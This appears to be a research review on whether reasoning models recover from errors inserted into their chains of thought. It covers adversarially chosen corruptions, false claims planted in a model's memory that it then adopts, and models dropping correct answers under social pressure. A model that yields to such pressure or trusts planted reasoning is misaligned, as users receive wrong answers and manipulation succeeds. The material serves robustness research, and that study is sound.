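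The comparisons are more reliable than the absolute levels. When the researchers tested the classifier on sentences chosen because they contained no doubt, it still detected doubt in 12%, so much of the 0.153 may be misclassification.

A model can doubt an inserted step even when the step is correct. In the problem about the two-digit number, the inserted step correctly wrote the new number as 500 + 10a + b. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B responded with "Wait, actually, that's correct" and worked through an example before moving on. Unfamiliar text can apparently trigger a check whether or not it is false. This matters for whether the two skills are the same, because a model's own error is seldom unfamiliar to it and so might not trigger the same check.

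An earlier experiment also suggests that odd-looking text can help a model recover. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, changed a number in a correct chain of thought and, in some cases, replaced ten letters earlier in the chain with random characters. On GSM8K, these typos raised Claude 3 Opus's recovery rate from 69.5% to 98.6%, although they gave no information about the arithmetic. Asking the model to notice and fix any mistakes raised the rate only to 76.8%. The typos also helped GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, but only by 5 and 10 points.

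The length of the chains suggests that the reasoning models also responded to falsehood. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's chains were 5% longer than the originals after a correct step and 20% longer after a wrong one. For the 14B model, the figures were 1% and 10%. Accuracy was nearly the same in both conditions. In eight of the nine models, a wrong step made the chains between 9% and 32% longer. The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote 390% more after a wrong step, but it wrote 404% more after a correct one, so the error doesn't explain the increase. Wikipedia text lengthened the chains more than any other change for seven of the nine models, and across all nine it added between 53% and 665%.

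Paraphrasing, by contrast, reduced doubt. The share of doubtful sentences was 0.068 in the paraphrased text and 0.076 in what the models wrote after it, about half the baseline. Seven of the nine models also wrote chains that were 22% to 62% shorter, and several lost accuracy. The 14B model solved 81.3% of the problems after an early paraphrase, compared with 99.0% after an early correct step.

Von Recum and colleagues conclude that the paraphrase removed the hedges and re-checks, and that the models then continued in the same confident style and lost their way of recovering from mistakes. If so, this result bears more directly on a model's own errors than their other results do, because a faithful paraphrase of a correct chain contains no mistake. Any mistake in the final answer is one the model made afterwards and didn't fix.

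That explanation is uncertain, because QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B also wrote shorter chains after a paraphrase, by 44% and 22%, yet still passed about 99% of the problems. Some paraphrases also changed the content. GPT-5.1 judged 93 of 100 maths paraphrases equivalent to the originals, so those changes could account for part of the 14B model's loss, though probably not all 18 points.

On the logic problems, von Recum and colleagues added the word "Wait" after each change to force a doubt. This raised the average pass rate by 20.5 points when the change was an early unrelated opening, but by less than one point when it was a wrong step, where most models had little room to improve.

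### Models without training in long reasoning

The nine models were all trained in long reasoning. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, tested five models without this training and two with it (QwQ Preview and R1). Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then inserted an error into this opening, such as changing "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5", and the tested model finished the solution. In a second version, all the models continued from the same edited openings, written by another model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K.

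| Model | No error | Error in own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| R1 (671B) | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

Silver and colleagues emphasise that models without reasoning training can recover from an inserted mistake, sometimes with an unprompted "Hold on". The two larger models could recover, but the three smaller ones failed about nine times in ten on problems they could otherwise mostly solve.

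Only QwQ Preview did much better with its own opening. Silver and colleagues found that it tended to skip its usual self-questioning when the opening was in another style. This resembles what happened to several models after a paraphrase, and it suggests that whether some models check their reasoning depends partly on the style of the text.

Silver and colleagues call the errors in a model's own opening "on-policy", but another model wrote those errors, so both versions of their test use inserted errors. They acknowledge that such errors may be unusually easy to catch. *Thought Branches* (2025) found a similar limit outside mathematics, where handwritten sentences inserted into a model's reasoning about blackmail or whistleblowing hardly changed what it did. Sentences the model could plausibly have written itself had larger effects.

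In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the openings of GSM8K's reference solutions with and without a change, which isolates the effect of the change. A wrong result in one equation lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points on average. Gemma 3 4B fell from 95% to 39%, GPT-4o-mini from 98% to 73%, and GPT-5.2 from 99% to 92%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost nothing.

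Some of these errors were absurd, such as 40 − 7 = 89. The models also seem to have treated the opening as something they had been given, which is closer to checking someone else's work than to continuing one's own, since Gemini corrected what it called a typo in "the partial solution".

The other four changes did less harm. Switching units partway through a solution lowered scores by 9 points on average, but that figure is hard to interpret because the arithmetic stays valid. GPT-4o-mini, for example, lost credit for answering 9,600 seconds instead of 160 minutes. Leaving out steps lowered scores by 2 points, and adding irrelevant ones lowered them by less than half a point.

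The last kind of change left the correct equation in place and added a claim after it that the problem's author thinks the result is something else. Scores fell by only 3 points on average. Gemma 3 4B lost 56 points when a wrong result replaced the right one and 7 points when both results were present. The changes differ in other ways too, but a model plausibly recovers more easily when it can copy the right number than when it has to work it out.

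### Copying, calculation and propagated errors

Yee and colleagues tested that idea in 2024, before long-reasoning models were common. They inserted three kinds of error into correct solutions by GPT-4. In 1234 × 5678, for example, writing 1235 instead of 1234 is a copying error, and the right number is still in the question. The dropped carry that gives 86252 is a calculation error. The right number appears nowhere in the text, so the model has to redo the sum. If the next line reads "86252 + 740400", the error has propagated, and the text contains the wrong number twice.

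The table shows how often GPT-4 still reached the right answer, in percent, on four sets of word problems.

| Problem set | Copying error | Calculation error | Propagated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 99.3 | 77.7 | 32.5 |
| ASDiv | 97.5 | 74.3 | 52.7 |
| SVAMP | 97.7 | 76.5 | 54.5 |
| GSM8K | 95.0 | 78.6 | 26.5 |

One of the failures shows that a model can correct an inserted mistake but keep a result calculated from it. In the problem, Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The altered working gave Samantha $123 and Daisy $173. GPT-4 then added $100, $125 and $173, correcting Samantha's amount without comment but keeping Daisy's, which was based on the mistake.

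Llama 3 70B also recovered more often from larger errors. On GSM8K, it recovered from 31.7% of errors when the number was off by 1 and 79.3% when it was off by 101.

These differences make it harder to compare inserted errors with a model's own. Insertion experiments usually cut the reasoning off right after the wrong step, before any later step depends on it. Studies that ask a model to review its finished solutions, as Li's does, mostly present errors that have already propagated into later steps. GPT-4's results on fresh and propagated calculation errors differed by 22 to 52 points, and all of these errors were inserted.

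The mix of inserted errors also differs from the mix that models make on their own. Yee and colleagues examined 74 faulty chains that GPT-4 had written on its own, and only 7 involved a calculation error that carried through the working. An experiment that inserts wrong sums therefore tests a kind of error that was uncommon in this sample.

### What it means to recover on a problem already solved

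Von Recum et al. and Yee et al. used only problems that the tested model had already solved, which makes a wrong answer after an insertion more likely to be due to the insertion. Silver et al. didn't filter problems this way. Command R7B got 59% of their harder competition problems right with no error and 18% with an error in the opening of its own reasoning. Some of the failures with an error have nothing to do with recovery, since the model often failed without one too.

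A model that has solved a problem once can often solve it again, so it can ignore the inserted step or start over without ever judging that the step was wrong. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) defines an extreme case, the "question-solvability confound", in which a model does about as well from the question alone as it does with a chain of thought. Its robustness to a corrupted chain is then weak evidence of how it uses the chain. Lanham and colleagues' easy science questions are an example.

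Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to distinguish the ways a model can reach the right answer despite an inserted error. They altered a step in correct solutions by Gemma 2 9B, then sorted the model's continuations by whether it passed over the error silently, corrected it explicitly or followed it to a wrong answer. The last three columns of the table are percentages of continuations.

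| Problem set | Accuracy before filtering | Passed over | Corrected | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (harder reasoning) | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

On GSM8K, Gemma resisted 96% of the inserted errors but explicitly corrected fewer than 2%. If b is the share of errors that a model passes over, and c is the share of the rest that it corrects, its recovery rate is

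b + (1 − b) × c

For Gemma on GSM8K, b is 0.945 and c is only about 0.29. The recovery rate is high because b is high, and b may reflect how easily Gemma solves these problems more than how well it checks them.

However, the split between passing over and correcting errors is unreliable. A language model did the sorting, and Jia and Mu found that rewording its instructions changed the share of recoveries it labeled silent from 4% to 89%. In a silent recovery, a model can also notice the error without mentioning it. The share of errors that Gemma followed is more reliable, except on BIG-Bench Hard, where some answers marked wrong were right. People who checked a random sample found that Gemma had followed 24% of the errors, not the 44% recorded for that sample. This was still higher than the 15% they found on MMLU.

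Even on problems it had solved, Gemma followed more of the inserted errors in the sets it found harder. It followed 64.5% of altered numbers on multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 3.9% on GSM8K. A small model distilled from R1, which had learned to reason at length, followed far fewer errors on the two harder sets (2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard).

Von Recum and colleagues used a stricter filter, keeping only problems that all nine models had solved. The problems therefore had to be easy enough for the 1.5B model, so they were probably easy for QwQ-32B. Its near-perfect recovery on them doesn't show how well it would recover from an error inserted into a problem at the edge of its ability, where it makes most of its own errors.

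## Corruption chosen to mislead, and why studies disagree about recovery

A model that recovers from nearly every inserted mistake may still be easy to mislead if someone can choose the mistake. Von Recum and colleagues measured high recovery rates, but these are averages over whatever errors another model happened to write, and an attacker needs only one error that works.

### Average case and worst case

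Let R(q, δ) be the probability that a model still answers question q correctly after someone inserts the error δ into its reasoning. Let D be the distribution from which an experimenter draws errors at random, and let Δ(q) be the set of errors that an attacker may use, such as all single wrong steps of up to 50 words. Then

average-case recovery = E_q [ E_{δ∼D} [ R(q, δ) ] ]

worst-case recovery = E_q [ min_{δ∈Δ(q)} R(q, δ) ]

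If the attacker may use any error that D can produce, worst-case recovery is never higher than average-case recovery, but the average doesn't determine how much lower it is. Suppose there are 100 questions with 100 possible errors each, and the model either always or never recovers from a given error. If it recovers in 9,500 of the 10,000 combinations, its average-case recovery is 95%. Its worst-case recovery depends on how the 500 failures are distributed across the questions.

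| Location of the 500 failures | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 5 errors on each of the 100 questions | 95% | 0% |
| All 100 errors on 5 questions | 95% | 95% |
| Scattered at random | 95% | about 0.6% |

In the last row, a question is safe only if the model recovers from all 100 of the question's errors, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. An attacker who knows the model could therefore defeat it on more than 99% of the questions. An attacker who knows nothing about the model and tries 14 random errors per question would still succeed on about half the questions.

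The rate at which a model catches its own errors is also an average, taken over the errors it tends to make. A model that passed a worst-case test by recovering from every error in a set would also recover from its own likely errors, provided the set included them. Failing the test shows only that the model doesn't recover from at least one error, which may be one it would never make.

Experiments use corruptions designed or picked because they seemed likely to mislead. They don't measure the worst case, because nobody can search every possible wrong step.

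### Recognising bad reasoning and recovering from it

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested four kinds of reasoning that doesn't help to answer the question:

- rambling that contains no information about the question
- reasoning about an unrelated question
- reasoning about a slightly altered question, such as one that asks for p(6) instead of p(8)
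- an attempt at the right question that ends in a wrong answer

The study used five models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, trained to reason using DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In one test, the models read a question and a piece of reasoning and judged whether the reasoning was useful. In the other, they continued from the same text, placed at the start of their own reasoning.

The large models recognised unrelated reasoning almost perfectly when asked, but they usually failed to recover when it was placed at the start of their own reasoning. Across all models and kinds of text, the largest loss was 92% of the original accuracy.

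The models did re-check their work. Yang and colleagues read 30 failures by the 70B model after short unrelated openings, and the model expressed doubt at least once in 29 of them. But it doubted details of the wrong problem, and in 28 of the 30 failures it kept working on that problem. In 16 of 30 successes, it noticed that it had been working on the wrong problem.

The contrast between recognising and recovering is weaker for reasoning that is actually wrong. The models were poor at identifying incorrect attempts at the right question and much better at approving correct ones, so they seem to have tended to approve anything on topic. The test may understate their ability, because they were told not to solve the question themselves, which is the obvious way to find an error.

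These incorrect attempts resemble a model's own errors more than most inserted text does. A 1.5B model from the same family wrote them while trying to answer, and Yang and colleagues kept complete lines of reasoning in which the mistake had already spread to the conclusion. Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points after these attempts and after full-length reasoning about an altered question, but the models still reached at most about half their normal accuracy. A general instruction to look for mistakes had almost no effect.

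Larger models did worse than smaller ones after short unrelated openings. The smallest of the five was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest, and two other model families showed a similar pattern. Aravindan and Kejriwal found the opposite effect of size with wrong equations, which reduced accuracy far more in small models than in large ones.

These results are compatible, because reasoning about another question may contain no false statements. Better arithmetic helps a model reject a wrong sum, but it doesn't help it detect that a correct sum belongs to a different problem. The larger models were also more likely to continue whatever reasoning was already in their context.

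Yang and colleagues considered studying the mistakes models make in undisturbed reasoning, but chose inserted text because it is simpler and, in their view, answers the same question. That view is hard to accept for the unrelated openings, since a model presumably rarely starts solving a different problem on its own.

### Stronger models that are easier to derail

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, ran a similar test on 15 open-weight models, but usually kept part of the model's own reasoning. They cut off a correct chain at one of five points, from the start to 80% of the way through, and added the words "Wait. Let me think" and the first fifth of the model's reasoning about a different question. A model that continued the added reasoning would answer the wrong question.

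The table shows results, as percentages, for six of the 15 models on 200 maths problems that all 15 solved in eight out of eight attempts. The last two columns are for a distraction placed at the start, first without and then with the model's own first paragraph before it.

| Model | Benchmark average | Recovery, all positions | Recovery at start | With own first paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
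| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5 | 60.6 | 44.0 | 89.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 | 97.0 | 100.0 |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 29.3 | 18.0 | 58.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.3 | 69.8 | 21.0 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0 | 71.8 | 32.5 | 75.0 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 | 16.5 | 55.0 |

Benchmark scores don't predict recovery across these 15 models. The rank correlation between benchmark average and recovery is about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero in so small a group. AM-Thinking-32B had the best benchmark average and the second-worst recovery, while Qwen3-1.7B, one of the smallest models, recovered almost every time, but these two cases don't show that stronger models are generally easier to derail.

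Distractions did the most damage at the start, before the model had written anything. The first paragraph of a chain usually restates the question, and Li and Goyal suggest that this gives the model something to return to. Keeping that paragraph doubled R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's recovery from distractions at the start.

But something else may have changed in that second run. The same model's recovery at the 20% cut also rose, from 66% to 94%, even though the first fifth of a chain should normally already contain its first paragraph. The restated question probably helps, but perhaps by less than the table suggests.

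### Altered results and social pressure

Models easily recognise unrelated reasoning, at least when asked, but a single changed digit is harder to spot. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) altered results in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and showed the altered text to five reasoning models as their "previous thought". The text was in the user's message, so the models were free to start again.

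In one case, R1 correctly multiplied 38,697,082 by 4,133,991 to get 159,973,388,714,262. After seeing a version with one digit changed, it worked through the multiplication again and reached the right final addition, but wrote the altered total as its result. On six word problems, R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao adopted the altered number every time, o1 about a third of the time, and o3-mini never.

Six problems are too few to rank the models, but the examples show that a model can copy a wrong result even when it has all the right numbers. In the arithmetic tests, models generally resisted errors better when more digits were changed. Yee and colleagues also found that Llama 3 recovered more often from larger errors.

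An attacker can also push for a different answer without supplying any reasoning. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked nine reasoning models multiple-choice questions and followed each correct answer with eight challenges in random order. These included "Are you sure?", an insult, a claim that most people disagree, and a suggestion of a specific wrong answer.

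The models differed widely in how often they changed a correct answer. GPT-OSS-120B did so at least once on 30 of the 621 questions it had got right, and Claude 4.5 on 347 of 664. Many of these changes were temporary. Averaged over the eight challenges, GPT-5.1 was right 98.9% of the time and Claude 4.5 86.3%. GPT-4o, an older model without training in long reasoning, was right 91.3% of the time.

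Li, Krishnan and Padman report that suggesting a wrong answer was the most or second most effective challenge against every model, while the effect of social pressure varied from model to model. Claude 4.5, for example, was particularly sensitive to the claim that most people disagree.

Their count of failures supports the first finding only weakly. The suggestion accounted for 155 failures, and two messages that merely questioned or rejected the answer accounted for 338, an average of 169 each. In any case, none of these messages contains a faulty argument, so a model that holds firm has resisted a person's opinion without having to find an error in any reasoning.

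### One model, three recovery rates

Three of these studies tested R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with very different results. Von Recum and colleagues found that it usually recovers. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* that it recovered only 12.4% of the time before they trained it.

| | von Recum and colleagues | Li and Goyal | Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues |
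|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | A wrong step | Reasoning about another question | False numbers or equations |
| Writer | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | The tested model | GPT-5 |
| Length | One step | 20% of the other chain | About 10% of the model's own chain |
| Position | 10% to 90% | 0% to 80% | 0% to 75% |
| Own reasoning before it | Always | Except at 0% | Except at 0% |
| Problems | Olympiad problems that all nine models solved | Maths problems that all 15 models solved 8 times out of 8 | GSM8K problems that the model solved 4 times out of 4 |
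| Score | At least 5 of 8 continuations correct | Share of answers correct | Share of answers correct |
| Recovery | 82–93% | 61% | 12% |

Difficulty can't explain the low figure. GSM8K consists of grade-school problems, so recovery should be easier there than on olympiad problems. Li and Goyal found that this model recovered 16% of the time on problems it normally solved once in eight attempts, and 59% on those it solved every time.

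Scoring explains only part of the gap. A model passes a problem when at least five of its eight continuations are correct, so its pass rate can be higher than its share of correct continuations. If all problems were equally hard, a model that got 70% of continuations right would pass about 81% of problems. But this effect is limited. The 1.5B model passed at least 81.6% of the problems at every cut point, so at least 0.816 × 5/8, or 51%, of its continuations must have been correct.

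Position matters, as Li and Goyal showed, but it doesn't fully explain why the studies disagree about recovery. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues inserted corruption at four points, including the very start. If the model had failed every time at the start and recovered 82% of the time at the other three points, its average would still be about 61%, assuming equal numbers of cases at each point.

The studies with the highest and lowest figures both usually kept some of the model's own reasoning before the corruption, so its presence doesn't explain the difference between them either. The models that Yang and colleagues tested had none of their own reasoning before the corruption, which may help explain why they did so badly.

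**Length** probably contributes. When Li and Goyal doubled the length of the distraction on a harder set of problems, the 1.5B model's recovery fell from 36% to 22%, averaged over the same four positions. Their distractions were all reasoning about other questions, and nobody has varied the length of a false calculation while keeping everything else the same.

Which model wrote the distractions made little difference in the one direct test. The 1.5B model recovered 69% of the time when the distractions came from five other models, compared with 61% when they were its own, and recovery rates for the other models tested changed by less than five points. But the distractions were all honest attempts at another question, so the test doesn't show what happens when a strong model deliberately writes a convincing mistake.

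GPT-5's mistakes may have been harder to notice than Qwen2.5's. GPT-5 was told to edit the model's own text lightly, for instance by changing "10 − 1 = 9" to "10 − 1 = 8", and to keep the style. Qwen2.5 instead added a new step, and the models in that experiment sometimes questioned its steps even when the steps were correct. Models might be less likely to check an edit written in their own style.

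If that is the explanation, the low figure may be the better guide to how the model handles its own errors, which are also in its own style. But no one has tested both kinds of corruption on this model under the same conditions. GPT-5 also didn't optimise its edits against the tested model, so even 12% is not a worst-case result.

The models may also simply have run out of tokens. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues limited replies to 1,024 tokens during training and don't give a separate limit for the tests. Li and Goyal allowed 32,000. A reasoning model could easily need more than 1,024 tokens to notice a mistake, go back and redo the work.

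Two other results make a problem with the set-up more likely. The 1.5B model scored only 58.7% on uncorrupted GSM8K problems, while Li and Goyal measured 84.2% for the same model on MATH-500, a harder test. Something seems to have lowered the model's GSM8K score even without inserted errors.

The four models that Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues tested also had almost the same recovery rates at the outset, between 12% and 15%, despite ranging from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In Li and Goyal's test, two of those models, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B, were 22 points apart. A token limit or strict rules about answer format could reduce such differences, but no one has tested either explanation directly.

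A control with no edits would help here too. If the model still failed most of the time under the same limits, the edits couldn't be the main cause of its failures.

The other two studies have a similar control. When the inserted step was correct instead of wrong, the 1.5B model's score in von Recum and colleagues' test rose by only about three points. Li and Goyal gave the 1.5B model correct partial solutions from stronger models, and it answered 98.5% of the problems it could reliably solve. Unfamiliar text by itself did almost no harm in Li and Goyal's set-up, so the distractions must account for most of the loss.

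The disagreement is only partly resolved. Length and position affect recovery, and the scoring rule exaggerates the gap, but these can't explain a recovery rate as low as 12%. The rest of the gap probably comes from subtler edits, a restrictive set-up, or both.

Until someone separates these causes, a recovery rate from one study can't be a baseline for how well a model catches its own errors in another study. Changing only the test can move the same small model's recovery rate from 12% to more than 80%.

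## Does it matter whose mistake it appears to be?

The length and position of an inserted mistake affect whether a model recovers from it, and who appears to have made the mistake may matter too. If models check what a user writes but trust what appears in their own turn, they could resist other people's faulty reasoning but often miss the same faults in their own.

### The same error under two labels

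Tsui measured this with a benchmark of three problem sets. The easiest has 286 trivial questions with a wrong answer attached, such as C for the letter that comes after A. The next has 1,313 GSM8K solutions in which GPT-4.1 planted a mistake that leads to a wrong answer. The hardest has 448 solutions from PRM800K, a collection of graded maths solutions, containing mistakes that a language model made on its own.

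Each faulty text appeared once in the user's message, where the model replied to it, and once in the model's own turn, where the model continued from it. Tsui then compares how often the model reached the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in own turn) / P(correct | error in user's message)

The blind spot is 0 if the model recovers equally often from errors in its own turn and errors in the user's message, and 1 if it never recovers from errors in its own turn. It is negative if the model recovers more often from errors in its own turn. If the model never recovers from errors in the user's message, the ratio is undefined, and Tsui sets the blind spot to 0.

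Llama 3.1 8B, for example, reached the right answer on 65.2% of the GSM8K problems when the error was in the user's message, and on 1.9% when it was in its own turn. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.019/0.652 = 0.971, or 97%. Because the blind spot is a ratio, it is a poor measure of how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost. On the PRM800K problems, the same model's accuracy fell only from 18.1% to 2.0%, but its blind spot was still 89%.

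The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models tested as non-reasoning models, including four Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched off. The table shows the 14 models' average accuracy, in percent. In the last column, the word "Wait" was added after errors in the model's own turn.

| Problem set | Own turn | User's message | Own turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9 | 91.0 | 95.7 |
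| GSM8K | 18.3 | 88.1 | 79.6 |
| PRM800K | 20.0 | 62.0 | 50.4 |

Larger commercial models have the blind spot too. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few closed models that allowed prefilling.

Most reasoning models had a blind spot near zero or below. R1-Distill-Llama-70B solved 88.9% of the GSM8K problems with the error in the user's message and 91.6% with it in its own turn. One exception was the 8B version, which still had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions. Qwen3-14B can run with its reasoning mode on or off. With an error in its own turn, its average accuracy was 11.7% with the mode off and 84.3% with it on. The weights are the same in both modes, so the model was capable of repairing most of these errors but usually didn't with the mode off.

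The two conditions differ in more than the label, though. A model that has just written "The answer is 3." has finished its reply and will most likely stop, whereas a model that has just received a message has to reply, and the obvious reply to a question with an answer attached is whether the answer is right. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the label from the position in the conversation, and so claims an effect of conversational role, not of authorship.

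### Two routes to a correction

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. These words give no information about the mistake, so the models must already have been able to fix most of these errors. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the figures don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct step.

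Tsui also looked for the effect of the label inside two of the models. At each layer of the network, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. Tsui recorded the activations h at the last token of each error under both labels, and averaged the difference over N errors:

d = (1/N) · Σᵢ (hᵢ(own turn) − hᵢ(user's message))

The errors are identical in the two conditions, so d should mostly reflect whose turn the text is in. Tsui calls d the conversational-role direction.

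To test whether this direction affects correction, he used steering, or adding a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs. He left the error in the model's own turn and subtracted a multiple of d at layer 13, which moves the activations towards those for a user's message. The table shows percent accuracy on the GSM8K problems.

| Model | No steering | Strength 3 | Strength 5 | Random vector, strength 5 | Error in user's message |
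|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 25.8 | 31.4 | 2.8 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.0 | 31.4 | 60.8 | 19.2 | 89.5 |

At strength 5, steering closed about half of the gap for Llama and three fifths for Qwen, while a random vector of the same length did almost nothing. The direction came from the GSM8K problems but also worked on the other two sets, except on the trivial questions for Qwen, whose blind spot there was already small. Strong steering had side effects. Llama's accuracy on the trivial questions rose from 13.6% to 48.6% at strength 3, then fell to 27.3% at strength 5. At strength 5, Llama also sometimes printed the marker that opens a model's turn before correcting the error, as if its own text had been a message to answer.

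"Wait" seems to work by another route. Tsui found that the word moves the activations along d as far as steering at a strength of 0.09 for Llama and 0.01 for Qwen. Even a strength of 1 raised Llama's accuracy on GSM8K only from 1.9% to 3.4%, so a shift of this size can't explain the effect of "Wait". He suggests that models learned from ordinary text that a second look tends to follow such words. The measurement covers only layer 13, and the two routes may still meet in later layers.

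Both routes may be weak by default because of what models imitate in training. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in the example replies of several public training sets. The median reply contained none in the ordinary sets, but 30 and 170 in two large sets of reasoning models' outputs.

He then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 of those reasoning examples, over 98% of them not about mathematics, and its blind spot on the three sets fell by 76.0% on average. That figure slightly overstates the improvement, because the model also got worse at correcting errors in the user's message. On GSM8K, its accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in its own turn, but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the error was in the user's message. If accuracy on the user's errors had stayed at 65.2%, the remaining blind spot would have been 44% instead of 35%. Still, most of the improvement is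 real, and the model can hardly have learned the missing arithmetic from examples that mostly contained none.

### A proposed theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to derive the blind spot mathematically. They let hₜ be the model's hidden state at step t and Jₜ the matrix that describes how a small change in hₜ₋₁ alters hₜ. Multiplying these matrices over a whole text gives an operator F, which carries a disturbance from the beginning to the end. The spectral radius ρ of F is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If ρ is below 1, applying F repeatedly makes any disturbance die out. Their main claim is that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1.

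The formal assumptions are that the matrices Jₜ are bounded, that each hidden state equals the previous one plus an update, and that F has a single leading eigenvalue. The second assumption is doubtful because a standard transformer adds updates to the hidden state from layer to layer, not from token to token.

A bigger problem is that the proof represents the two kinds of error differently. It treats a model's own error as a disturbance of the hidden state, which F can amplify, and a user's error as fixed tokens that the model evaluates against an undisturbed context. In Tsui's benchmark, both errors are fixed tokens. Even when a model makes an error itself, that error is already in its context as a token when it computes the next token. The theory therefore assumes much of the difference it is meant to explain.

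It also gives a condition for when a word like "Wait" will work. If κ is the size of the disturbance that the word causes, relative to the hidden state, then the word should trigger correction when

κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

Petrova and Vejsiu report ρ = 1.31 for Llama 3 8B, which gives a threshold of −0.13. Since κ can't be negative, any word should work. They concede that the threshold is vacuous when ρ is 1 or more, which is where the theory predicts a blind spot. To recover the effect of "Wait", they use ρ = 0.95, where there should be no blind spot to remove. In their proof, they also derive that κ must be below the threshold, then conclude that it must be above.

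The reported ρ was above 1 for two text models with a blind spot and below 1 for two reasoning models without one. Many other properties would also separate those pairs, so this is weak support for the theory.

### Pointing out a mistake or quietly avoiding it

Tsui scored final answers, whereas Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested whether a model says that a particular claim is wrong. They inserted a false claim into the model's reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and kept the cases where the model continued without correcting it. Then they told the model to audit its reasoning. In some conditions they also repeated the claim, word for word, as a user message, calculator output or an entry in the system's memory.

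Repeating the claim under another label made models much more likely to reject it explicitly. At least one label produced a significant increase in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, and in those ten the best label raised the explicit rejection rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. In a small check, DeepSeek-R1 rejected every claim under every label, so it had no room to improve.

Much of the effect came from setting the claim apart from the rest of the text. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 72B rejected the claim on 30 arithmetic problems.

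| How the claim reappears | Explicitly rejected |
|---|---|
| Not repeated | 16.7% |
| In square brackets | 33.3% |
| After the word "NOTE" | 36.7% |
| Inside a tag with no meaning | 40.0% |
| In a system message, tagged as memory | 70.0% |

The first and last rows differ by 53 points, and 23 of those came without any change of speaker. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning added only 7 points, which could be chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that models can check a claim in their own reasoning but have trouble treating it as a separate thing to reject. An external label gives them something to name, as in "the memory says X".

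Relabelling made no significant difference to the final answers. Models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. With 30 problems per setting, changes of up to 17 points were not significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on accuracy. But the result fits with Tsui's. The instruction to audit already prompts the model to check, and the label may then mainly affect what the model says about the error.

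A separate test suggests that the label can still affect answers. Chen and colleagues planted false claims in arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5 72B had solved correctly. The model adopted the claim 83% of the time when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from outside. Adding one sentence that told the model to treat the memory as true and not verify it raised adoption of outside claims from 3.3% to 70%.

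### Mistakes the models really made

In all of these experiments, the error presented as the model's own was inserted by someone else. GPT-4.1 wrote the GSM8K errors, and even the genuine errors in the PRM800K set came from a different model. The blind spot measurement compares inserted errors labeled as the user's with inserted errors labeled as the model's, so it can't show how models treat errors they made themselves.

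In a smaller check on models' real errors, Tsui collected wrong solutions that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had written and left uncorrected, then showed each model its own solutions as if they came from the user. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the problems.

Llama 3.1 8B shows the contrast most clearly. When errors appeared in the user's message, it recovered from 65.2% of those planted in GSM8K solutions, but from only 9.9% of its own errors on a set of maths problems that included some at olympiad level. Leaving out the two hardest sources of problems raised the second figure only to 12.4%. Presenting a model's own errors as the user's evidently doesn't make them as easy for it to fix as planted ones. This would make sense if the errors that survive in a model's solutions are mostly misunderstandings.

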